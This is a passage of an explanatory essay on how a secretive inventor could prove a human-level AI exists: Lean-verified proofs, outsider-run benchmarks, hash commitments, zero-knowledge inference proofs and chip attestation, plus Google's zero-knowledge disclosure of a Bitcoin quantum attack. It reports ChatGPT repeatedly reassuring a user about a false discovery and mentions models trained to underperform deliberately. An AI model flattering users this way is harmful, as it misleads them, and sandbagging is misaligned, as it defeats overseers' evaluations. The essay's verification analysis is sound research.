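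However, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* noted that this was also one of the few results OpenAI did not get by its standard procedure, which was mostly a single prompt, and that people had edited the write-up. The experts' work is good evidence for the theorem but weaker evidence of what the model can do on its own.

### What the Lean check does and doesn't cover

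Lean establishes that a proof follows from its starting points, but somebody still has to check that the code states the theorem people care about. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code contained a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

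Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave a much cleaner demonstration on 20 November, when he released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with only a four-page note in ordinary language. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified both the statement and the proof about a day later. They ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy, so that hostile code in the original could not interfere.

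Alpöge had also said that his work with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days after the announcement, he admitted that this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The admission did not weaken the proof, because the checkers had never relied on his word. His colleagues soon cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and the shorter version also passed its checks.

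Strangers confirmed an extraordinary result in about a day without seeing any weights, and a lone inventor could hardly hope for better treatment. A machine-written proof may also teach its readers little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes mathematicians who believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from its 166 pages. They were unhappy about this, but it might please an inventor with a secret to protect.

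The inventor has to publish the answer. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not judge the claim.

### Who or what found the answer?

A checked proof shows a theorem is true, whoever found it. OpenAI said a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it did not publish the prompts. Sutherland thought people should treat such claims as unverified until they could use the model and repeat the results.

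OpenAI also did not say which problems the model had failed to solve, so nobody could tell whether the ones it solved were the hard ones. If each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model solved about 9% of them. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them, and suggested that the model had generated them itself. One user quoted by thezvi claimed to have solved some of the problems earlier with models already on sale.

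It can also be unclear how much of a result came from other people. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier–Stokes, and they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Scientific American traced the key step in another recent AI result to a combination of ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Combining published ideas is legitimate, and human mathematicians do it all the time, but it makes it harder to say how much the machine contributed.

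Someone who receives one great proof from a stranger will reasonably suspect that the stranger is a great mathematician rather than the owner of a transformative AI. Alpöge described his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a joint effort with Claude. According to the letter reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he found the general approach and steered Claude to the right setting, and Claude then went far beyond him. Meanwhile, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he said it was far from ready.

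Several hundred results in a few weeks, from number theory to quantum physics, are much harder to explain that way. This is Yampolskiy's volume argument applied to answers that a computer can check. An inventor using it would need many results from many fields, and would do best to let outsiders pick the problems.

Even then the evidence would mostly concern mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Most intellectual work has no equivalent of Lean to check it. A business plan takes years to test, and good judges can disagree about a legal argument. The inventor can prove superhuman ability in a few subjects fairly easily, but proving generality will take longer and need some human judgement.

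### Tests that outsiders control

The First Proof challenge of February 2026 closely resembled Tartaglia's contest. Mathematicians set ten research problems in their own specialities, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the setters solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on all ten. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct. Another attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. OpenAI's researchers sometimes prompted the model along the way, so the results did not measure only the model's ability.

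The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle tests that Land entered, regularly does this. It uses one set of unpublished puzzles to test commercial models through their makers' online services, and the makers agree not to retain the questions. It reserves another unpublished set for its competition, in which programs run without an internet connection and entrants must publish their code to win a prize. A secretive inventor could accept testing through an online service, but not the competition's terms.

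Under the first arrangement, the inventor keeps the weights and the foundation keeps the answers, but the foundation can only score the system connected to the service that day. In December 2024 it tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored 75.7% on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 within the foundation's cost limit. When it tested o3 again after the public release in April 2025, the model scored about 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. This was not improper, but it means that a buyer may not learn much from a private system's verified score about the system that is eventually delivered.

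Hidden questions also lose their value as a test if they leak. Von Ahn and colleagues did not count a test as a CAPTCHA if it depended on a secret database, because someone who obtained the database could pass without any advance in AI. ARC Prize accepts this weakness in order to use questions that a model has probably not seen.

A high score is still not an official finding that somebody has built AGI. No public body makes such findings, but a contract can provide for one. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would have to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research could also end then. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want the finding sooner than Microsoft did. The announcement did not name the panel's members or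 set out a test.

An inventor could put a similar clause in a contract of sale and write down the tests in advance. The panel would decide only whether the buyer had to pay, and other people could still disagree.

### Sincere false claims

Most people who wrongly claim a great discovery probably believe it, and experts make this mistake too. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The man who runs the website listing these problems replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. The model had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

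Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, had no experts around him to object. According to press reports of August 2025, he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. A question about the number pi grew into a supposed new branch of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked the chatbot whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He wrote to security specialists and government agencies to warn them. He gave up the idea after describing it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

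A true inventor's letter would look much the same, because it would also come from an unknown person claiming an enormous and dangerous discovery, probably with pages of fluent supporting material from an AI. Suppose that one such letter in 100,000 is true, and that a quick check passes every true claim and one false claim in a hundred. After a claim passes one check, the odds are still about 1,000 to 1 against it. Passing a second independent check brings them to 10 to 1 against. Passing a third makes the claim more likely true than false, but few people will do three checks for a stranger.

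Fluent writing used to work as a rough first check, but chatbots have made it nearly worthless. Real results can also look unconvincing. Infobae reported that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Asking another AI is also unreliable. Gemini was right about Brooks, but Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, when asked about OpenAI's release, called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. thezvi found that some models rejected such a set of results as impossible.

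The inventor's best chance is to send something that a computer can check, with a statement short enough for a specialist to read in a few minutes. Alpöge got his answer in about a day, but he was a known mathematician at a famous company, and people put aside other work to examine 17 million lines of code. An unknown inventor should probably send a much shorter file.

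## Can the inventor prove the claim without showing the system?

Tests of the system's answers can't show what produced them, or that a buyer will get the system that passed. Cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and attestation can each provide part of this evidence while the weights stay secret. Commitments take almost no effort. Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation take more, and each requires people to trust different things.

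### Sealing a claim with a fingerprint

Galileo used a crude form of commitment. In 1610 he announced a discovery as a string of 37 jumbled letters. Some months later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence saying he had observed the highest planet, Saturn, to be triple. The two extra bodies were its rings, which his telescope could not resolve. If a rival had reported the same thing in the meantime, Galileo could have shown he knew it first.

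Johannes Kepler tried to solve the anagram and rearranged its letters into a clumsy Latin line about two moons of Mars. Mars does have two moons, though nobody saw them until 1877. So an anagram doesn't commit its author to a single meaning, and a dishonest astronomer could have waited to see which reading proved correct, then claimed that one.

In 1676 Robert Hooke published a discovery as an anagram, ceiiinosssttuv, with its fourteen letters in alphabetical order. Two years later he gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis*, meaning that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. A modern computer can run through the roughly 1.2 billion possible orders of those letters in minutes, so a short anagram doesn't hide much either.

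A hash function does both jobs far better. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The standard function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to recover a file from its fingerprint except by guessing.

Guessing works if the secret is short. A rival who suspects that the fingerprint hides a single word can hash the whole dictionary in under a second. The inventor therefore puts a long random number r in front of the file F and publishes

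C = H(r, F),

where H is the hash function.

Suppose the inventor finishes a file of weights on 1 March, draws r and publishes C. Eighteen months later a large laboratory announces human-level AI, and the inventor wants credit. The inventor gives r and the file to a judge, who recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches C, the inventor had exactly that file by 1 March, because changing a single character would have changed the fingerprint.

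The judge has to trust the hash function and the date. A date on the inventor's own website is weak evidence, but a newspaper advertisement is good enough. In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described a service that links each new fingerprint to the earlier ones, which makes it very hard to add a backdated entry. Public blockchains now offer much the same service.

Any file produces a fingerprint that looks just as good, so the fingerprint doesn't show whether the inventor's file works. Once the inventor opens the commitment, the judge can run the weights and confirm that they work, and so that they already worked on 1 March, but the judge then has a copy of a human-level AI.

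A commitment also doesn't prove that the person who made it created the file or had the idea first. The file could be stolen, or somebody else may have had the same idea earlier and kept quiet, as dal Ferro did with his cubic rule. A fraud could also commit to a thousand vague recipes and open only the one that later turned out to be right. This is much harder with a working system than with a one-page idea, since nobody can prepare a thousand working AIs.

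The inventor can limit what the judge sees by cutting the file into pieces, hashing each piece, and then hashing the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. This is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. With 1,024 pieces, the inventor can reveal one by showing that piece and ten fingerprints, while keeping the other 1,023 hidden.

Nobody can tell from a bare fingerprint that there is something to steal, so even an inventor who intends to stay silent for years should probably publish one now.

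### Blum's theorem that nobody else can claim

Opening a commitment reveals the secret. In 1986 the computer scientist Manuel Blum showed mathematicians how to avoid this in his paper "How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It". Yampolskiy's chapter title, quoted earlier, echoes Blum's title.

Blum's method uses a map of towns and roads. On some maps a traveller can make a round trip that visits every town exactly once, but finding such a trip on a large map can be extremely hard. Blum relied on the known result that anyone can turn a mathematical statement into a map that has such a trip exactly when the statement has a proof of a given length. Someone who knows the proof can work out the trip.

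The prover convinces a sceptic of this in rounds.

1. The prover gives the towns new names at random and commits separately, for each pair of towns, to whether a road joins them.
2. The sceptic tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover opens everything and reveals the renaming, so the sceptic can check that this really is the agreed map.
4. On tails, the prover opens only the roads on the round trip. The sceptic sees a loop through every town but doesn't know which town is which.

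A prover who doesn't know a round trip can prepare for heads or tails but not both, so they have a 50% chance of failing each round. Their chance of passing all 20 rounds is about one in a million. The sceptic learns nothing useful, because they see only a map they already had if the coin lands heads, or a loop through towns with random names if it lands tails.

The sceptic can't convince anyone else either, so nobody but the prover can claim the theorem. A third person who reads the record may suspect that the prover and the sceptic agreed on the coin tosses beforehand, which would have let the prover produce the record without having a proof.

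Modern systems usually take the "coin tosses" from a hash of the prover's own commitments, because the prover can't control the hash's output. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check without talking to the prover. But a thief can copy the file and present it as their own, so the proof should also cover the inventor's name or public key.

### What a proof about an AI would say

"This program is as intelligent as a person" is not a mathematical statement, so nobody can prove it in this way. The inventor has to prove something more modest about a particular answer. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, set out the usual form. The architecture A, meaning the network's layout and the operations it performs, is public, along with the question x, the answer y and the commitment C. The weights W are secret. With the random number from before, the claim is:

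There exist W and r such that H(r, W) = C and A(W, x) = y.

A verifier can check the proof without access to W. To produce the proof, the inventor's computer writes the model's whole run as a very long list of equations between whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and then shows that a random combination of the equations holds. If even one equation is false, the combination almost certainly fails.

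Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. Multiplying a matrix with *a* rows and *n* columns by one with *n* rows and *b* columns takes about *a* × *n* × *b* multiplications. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a random number to reduce each side of the calculation to a single value and compares the two, so the proof needs only about *a* × *n* + *n* × *b* constraints. If all three dimensions are 1,000, that is two million constraints, compared with a billion multiplications. For operations that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the systems use lookup tables. The tables in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) have 65,536 entries.

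The equations use whole numbers but real models use rounded decimals, so the inventor usually proves something about a whole-number copy of the system. The copy can be slightly worse. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) made a copy of a public model with 32.5 billion weights. The copy's next word-piece matched the original's 86.3% of the time, and it scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. The difference doesn't matter much to an inventor, since a copy that passes the test is itself valuable.

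The inventor should publish C first, then receive new questions, and then answer them and give the proof. If the judges published their questions before the inventor committed to W, the "weights" could simply contain the answers.

Unlike tests of the output, this also rules out a person or a rented model secretly supplying the answers, since those answers would not follow from A and W. But the proof covers only the calculation. Many AI systems search the web or run other programs while they work, and a person could feed in hints that way. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the truth of such outside material among the things its proofs don't cover. A hidden instruction to the model could also contain the answer, unless the inventor committed to that instruction beforehand. The cleanest test would have no tools and no hidden text.

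The proof also cannot show where W came from. The inventor might have stolen the weights, trained them on the answers of another company's model, or slightly modified a free one. Gong and colleagues add that a valid proof does not show how much computation the prover did.

### Proving a score

Proving one answer won't persuade many people. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* how to prove a model's score on a whole test. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the person checking it.) They convert the model into a standard format and then into a set of equations, run it on every test question, and make a proof for each answer. Every proof includes the same fingerprint of the model's weights, so the owner can't switch models between questions.

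The owner can publish all the proofs together so that anyone can add up the score. But this also reveals the answers, which others could use to train their own models (distillation). Alternatively, the owner can make one further proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score. This takes more computation, and somebody has to check the program that marks the answers.

After the test, a customer who doubts an answer can use the fingerprint to challenge the owner to prove that it came from the tested weights. South and colleagues suggest giving the answer at once and proving its origin afterwards, perhaps only for a random sample of answers. These checks would catch a mismatch like the one between the tested and released versions of OpenAI's o3.

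Their demonstrations used small models, including one that recognises handwritten digits and a language model tested on a sample of programming problems. A language model needs a separate proof for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, though several computers can produce these proofs in parallel.

### What the proofs cost

For years, the main objection to cryptographic proofs of inference was the computation they required. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) still put the usual overhead at a thousand times the original calculation or more. The newest systems have much lower overhead.

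| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | one A100 chip | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, about 16.2 billion of them used for each token | one H100 chip | 223 seconds for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters | one RTX PRO 6000 card | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
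| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | one RTX 6000D card | 450 seconds for one reply, by spot checks |

Solberg, who compiled the figures for the first three, divides each of the times by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, and Anthropic's FlashProve took 0.56. The time fell 54-fold in about two years, partly because of a faster chip.

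Some older estimates of the time required were too high. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeated a calculation that, for a 2,000-token answer, zkLLM would need about 23 days to make the commitments and 18 days to generate the proofs. But the owner has to commit to the weights only once, which took zkLLM 986 seconds, or about 16 minutes. Sable also covers a whole reply with one proof.

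The systems don't all prove the same thing, however. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the first token after the prompt. At the speed in the table, each token takes about 9 seconds, so checking a 1,000-token answer this way would take 2.6 hours on one chip. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard.

Sable checks every token, and its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the answer. Solberg prices the proof in the table at 6.4 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a set of secret weights. An inventor could perhaps risk releasing a few proofs, but would probably prefer to release none.

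FlashProve-Next is the work of one independent researcher, Song, and has not been peer reviewed. Song wants to prove the calculations companies actually run, including rounded decimals and hidden instructions, so the system checks random samples of the calculation. Proving takes about 103 times as long as answering. With the default settings, a cheat could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. A customer checking whether a company has switched to a cheaper model may tolerate that, but such a proof can't show that no human helped, because a human could have written nearly half the answer. Lowering the limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song also says that a full proof of secrecy for the fast version is unfinished.

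The methods that need less computation don't suit this inventor. Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by opening a few random paths through the network, but their method reveals information about the model and gives weaker assurance. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the checker reruns the model and compares the results, so the checker must already have the weights.

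Suppose the inventor's system uses 100 billion parameters for each token and generates a million tokens of reasoning on one hard problem. At FlashProve's rate, the proof would take about 16 hours on one H100 and cost less than $50 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The real cost would be higher, because FlashProve's measurements used short texts and one part of the calculation grows with the square of the text's length. Even a hundred times as much would be cheap for evidence of human-level AI. So cost is no longer a good reason to dismiss such a proof, at least for systems that resemble today's language models.

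Anyone relying on the proof must trust the program that checks it and some mathematical assumptions. FlashProve uses the Lean proof checker to verify the mathematics of its protocol, but only tests the actual programs.

### When the architecture is the secret

The formal claim made A public. That suits a company whose competitors already know roughly how its models are built and lack only the weights, but suits some inventors very badly.

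How much the inventor gives away by publishing the architecture, A, depends on where the discovery lies. If the discovery is a better way of training an ordinary network, publishing A reveals little, because the training method isn't part of A. If it is a new kind of network, A is a large part of the method. With Byrnes's brain-like system, the inventor would have to reveal even more. Byrnes expects human-level AI to keep learning while it works, so the learning rule would be part of the calculation, and the inventor would have to publish it to prove anything.

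Most systems reveal part of the model's architecture. FlashProve publishes the model's main dimensions. South and colleagues say their proofs reveal the general type of network, though later versions might hide details such as the number of layers. Song aims to hide the layout completely, but the present version fixes its rough shape and does not yet hide which family of architectures the model belongs to.

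In principle there is a way out. The inventor can make the public part a general-purpose computer and treat the whole AI program as secret data:

There exist a program P, weights W and a random number r such that H(r, P, W) = C and a standard computer running P with W on x gives y.

Existing general-purpose provers can prove that a secret program produced a given output, revealing nothing about its architecture except perhaps how long it ran. In 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to back a claim about an undisclosed quantum attack on encryption. But general-purpose provers can't use the shortcuts that make proofs about matrices fast. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) considers them impractical for heavy work such as running an AI model on graphics chips. An inventor with a small, efficient system might be able to prove how it produced a short answer. Other inventors must, for now,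 either reveal part of the method or rely on a trusted chip.

### A sealed test on a protected chip

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the computer's owner and operating system cannot read. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write such a chip's attestation as

σ = Sign(H(program), n),

where the chip signs with a secret key that never leaves it, and n is a fresh random number from whoever is asking. The number stops anyone from replaying an old statement. The person asking uses the maker's public key to check that the chip is genuine and that the fingerprint belongs to the expected program.

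This allows a test in which neither side shows the other anything. The evaluator has secret questions, and the inventor has secret weights.

1. Both sides read the test program, which is public, and compute its fingerprint.
2. They ask the chip for an attestation and check that it is running that program.
3. The inventor sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions with a marking scheme, both encrypted so that only the sealed program can read them.
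4. The program runs the model, marks the answers and releases a signed statement with the score and the fingerprints of the weights and the questions.

The output should be very small. Duddu and He warn that a model in a sealed environment can still leak one party's secrets through its answers. An evaluator might ask the AI how it works, and a human-level AI could probably explain it well. If the only output is the number of correct answers to 100 questions, there are 101 possible results, which is less than 7 bits of information. Repeated tests would leak more, so the inventor should limit their number.

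Imamura's October 2026 paper works out much of this. A public auditing program on the protected chip takes in a private file, together with public settings that specify which checks to run. It produces a signed certificate containing the file's fingerprint, the settings and the verdict. The certificate proves that the file got that verdict under those settings. A server that later runs the same file can report the same fingerprint, so a customer can tell that the audited system is the one answering.

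Imamura sketches how this would work for the secret weights of a language model, with a benchmark score as the result. The working prototype did a much simpler task, running a security checker on a Python program. The settings are also public, so an evaluator who wanted to keep the test questions secret would have to include only a fingerprint of them in the settings. Nobody seems to have demonstrated the complete arrangement on a leading AI system.

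Attestation can also keep the architecture secret, because the private file can include the program that runs the model. The public program around it must then block all outside connections while the questions are inside. Otherwise the private program could send the questions to a person or a rented model and pass on the reply.

It also adds little computing overhead. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which protection slowed a busy server by 2.9% and a server handling one request at a time by 15.4%, compared with the forty- to hundredfold overheads of recent proof systems. However, the inventor would need a chip with this feature, which ordinary gaming cards lack.

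The inventor could still run many tests and show only the good results. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that the people relying on a certificate say in advance which test they want. They should probably also ask how many times the inventor has run it.

### Why trust moves to the chip maker

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, an attestation relies on the chip's key staying secret. Anyone who has a valid key can sign a statement about a test that never took place. Both sides must therefore trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and kept its own keys safe.

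The security of the test also depends on who has the machine. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers extracted signing keys by attaching equipment costing less than a thousand dollars to a computer's memory. An inventor who runs the test at home has the motive and the opportunity to do this. If the evaluator hosts the test, the inventor has to worry about the weights being stolen.

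Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host and suggests large cloud companies, which tightly control access to their buildings. That may be fine for ordinary business software, but the inventor of a human-level AI would be sending the only copy of the secret to a building owned by a multinational corporation. Yampolskiy lists multinational corporations and governments among those who would want to steal such a system, and a government might be able to compel the host, the chip maker or both.

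Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a chip that rivals could trust without trusting its maker. Anyone could inspect its design, all parties could monitor its manufacture, and a sealed case would wipe the keys if anyone tampered with it. They want it to withstand attacks by states. They are confident that some version is feasible, but it needs years of development and early versions may be less secure.

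They also point out that nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model's makers trained it to do badly on purpose. This is a serious problem if the inventor also wants to prove that the system *cannot* do something dangerous, though it hardly matters when the aim is a high score.

A certificate can also lose its validity if someone finds a serious flaw in the chip. The manufacturer then withdraws its approval of the affected version, and the inventor has to run the test again on repaired hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, can still be checked as long as the mathematics behind it remains sound.

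### Three tools and four claims

The tools work best together, linked by one commitment. An inventor could publish C today, take a sealed test next year on weights that match it, and later prove that those weights produced a few chosen answers, for people who don't trust the chip. If the architecture is secret, the inventor would have to rely mostly on the sealed test.

| Claim | Commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation |
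|---|---|---|---|
| I had it first | Yes, once opened, if the date is reliable. It can't show that nobody had it earlier. | Only if the proof or its commitment has a reliable date | Only if the certificate or the commitment has a reliable date |
| It works | No. Someone has to open the file and run it. | Yes, for the answers proved, if the questions came after the commitment | Yes, for the test that was run, if the chip's key is safe |
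| It is this system | Yes, but only by opening the file | Yes, without opening it, because each proof refers to the same commitment | Yes, if the running system reports the same fingerprint |
| No human or other model helped | No | Yes while it was answering, without tools or uncommitted hidden text. The weights may still be stolen or copied from another model. | Yes while it was answering, if the program cut off outside connections. The weights may still be stolen or copied from another model. |

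## What happened when a team proved a dangerous discovery and withheld it?

In March 2026 a team led by Google Quantum AI, Google's quantum computing laboratory, published a zero-knowledge proof that it had found a way to break the signatures that protect Bitcoin using much less computing than earlier methods. The team withheld the method itself. Yampolskiy had proposed doing roughly the same with an AI. Two months later a researcher in France published a method that needed about as much computing as the team's.

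The quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, called this the first new mathematical result he had seen announced this way, though he recalled the Italian mathematical duels of the 1500s. He doubted that withholding the attack would help much, since other groups now knew that an attack needing fewer resources existed and might soon find it.

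### What the team had found

To spend bitcoin, the owner signs with a private key, which is a secret number k. The matching public key is a point Q on a curve called secp256k1. There is a rule for adding two points on this curve to get a third, and Q is the sum of k copies of a fixed point G, written Q = kG. Calculating Q from k is quick, but an ordinary computer has no practical way to calculate k from Q. Anyone who could do that could spend the owner's bitcoin.

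Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do it. Nobody has built one nearly that large, so researchers estimate what the attack would need. They count logical qubits, the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, the demanding operations that largely determine how long it runs. The attack's circuit, a quantum program written out as a sequence of gates, adds points 28 times, and these additions use most of the computing resources.

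In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney recalls that about a year earlier, while working at Google, he found a better way to add points on an elliptic curve. He says it cut the computing resources needed for a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography by a factor of ten. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues announced two versions of the full attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

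Each logical qubit consists of hundreds of physical ones. The team estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, compared with about 9 million in an earlier estimate for a different type of machine. If the computer did the first half of the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to intercept one before it is recorded.

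### Why it kept the circuits back

Gidney had published improvements like this before and meant to publish this one, but others objected, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. He puts the chance that a quantum computer able to break this cryptography will exist within years at between 10% and 50%. If one did, some companies, especially hardware makers, would not have replaced their vulnerable systems in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders.

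People who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker privately, wait for a repair and then publish. Babbush and colleagues argued for waiting much longer than the usual few months in this case, because the flaw is hard to repair. A blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, changes its rules only when enough of its users agree. As many as 2.3 million bitcoins are also in vulnerable accounts unused for a long time. If the owners have lost their keys, no software update can move the coins to safety.

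The team thought saying nothing was also dangerous, since people who overestimate how difficult an attack would be will put off preparing for it. But an estimate from Google without supporting evidence might have caused a panic, and the value of a cryptocurrency depends partly on public confidence. The team therefore wanted to publish an estimate that strangers could check. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, said that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to do the same.

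### What the proof stated

The team wrote its circuit in a secret file and published the file's fingerprint. It then proved that the file with this fingerprint contains a circuit that

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits,
- uses at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates on average, and at most 17 million operations of all kinds,
- adds points correctly on 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit's own hash.

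A second proof covered the other version, with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Each of the 28 additions in the whole attack also needs about 0.2 million gates to look up points in a table. This brings the low-qubit version to 2.9 million gates per addition and about 81 million in total, within the announced 90 million.

The team derived the test inputs from the circuit to stop itself from cheating. If it had chosen the inputs, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit happened to get right. If it had used a fixed public list, it could have built a circuit that worked only on that list. An outsider could have chosen the inputs after seeing the fingerprint, but then everyone else would have had to trust the outsider. Under the team's method, changing a single gate produces 9,024 new inputs, so a designer can't know the test until the design is finished.

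A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of at most

0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

A cheat could add operations that do nothing, which changes the fingerprint, and keep trying until a favourable set of inputs came up. At those odds, even a billion attempts would almost certainly fail. A circuit that was wrong on only one input in 10,000, however, would pass about 41% of the time without any tricks. But Shor's method tolerates a small share of wrong answers, so the team only needed to show that the circuit was nearly always right.

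Two days after the announcement, the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software described what the proof left out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*. The proof covered only one addition. To get to the full attack, readers still had to rely on published techniques and their own reasoning about how errors build up over 28 additions. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits assumed error rates that engineers had achieved only on small machines.

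### The false proof in April

On 17 April, *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a false proof that Google's original verifier accepted as valid. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, beating Google's on every count. Trail of Bits had found bugs in the program that tested the secret circuit, and had made no discovery about quantum computing.

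Google corrected the program, and Trail of Bits said the scientific claims were unaffected. Any specialist would have been suspicious of a claim of zero Toffoli gates, but Trail of Bits could have chosen a more believable number, and nobody checking the proof could have known that the number was false.

The mathematics of zero-knowledge proofs had correctly established that a program ran on a secret file and reached a certain result, but the program was faulty. For about two weeks, the proof was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared, and people who believed the estimate were in practice relying on Google's reputation, which a lone inventor would not have.

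Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had released the program with good documentation. An inventor would do well to publish the checking program some time before the proof and invite people to attack it.

The engineer also tried to guess what was in the secret circuit, although he had found quantum programming much harder than expected. The published qubit count was too low for the known methods of modular division, a step in adding points, so he inferred that Google had probably found a way to do it with fewer qubits. The limits stated in a proof can therefore help rivals by showing roughly how good a solution has to be and sometimes where to look for it.

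### The circuits in June

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, gives full descriptions and code for two circuits. The circuits use about 1.5% more qubits and roughly a tenth fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. Schrottenloher tested them on 10,000 random inputs and found them about as reliable as Google's.

He took the main idea from an earlier paper by members of the Google team. The demanding part of adding points is the division, which uses a version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A quantum computer can't simply throw away its intermediate results, and storing them takes a lot of memory. The idea is to store only a record of which steps the calculation took, and replay the steps from that record when the rest of the calculation needs them.

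Google's researchers had used this trick for a different quantum algorithm in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025), where they wrote that they expected the techniques to be useful for elliptic-curve cryptography. Gidney says the team always knew that anyone could work out its secret by reading its old papers and connecting the ideas in them. He did not expect the secret to last the year.

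He concludes from this that, in general, keeping one discovery secret requires keeping related ones secret. Quantum circuits for different purposes share the same basic parts, so an improvement to one tends to improve the rest. A researcher who wants to hide the most dangerous use therefore has to hide the harmless ones too.

### Gidney's three reasons

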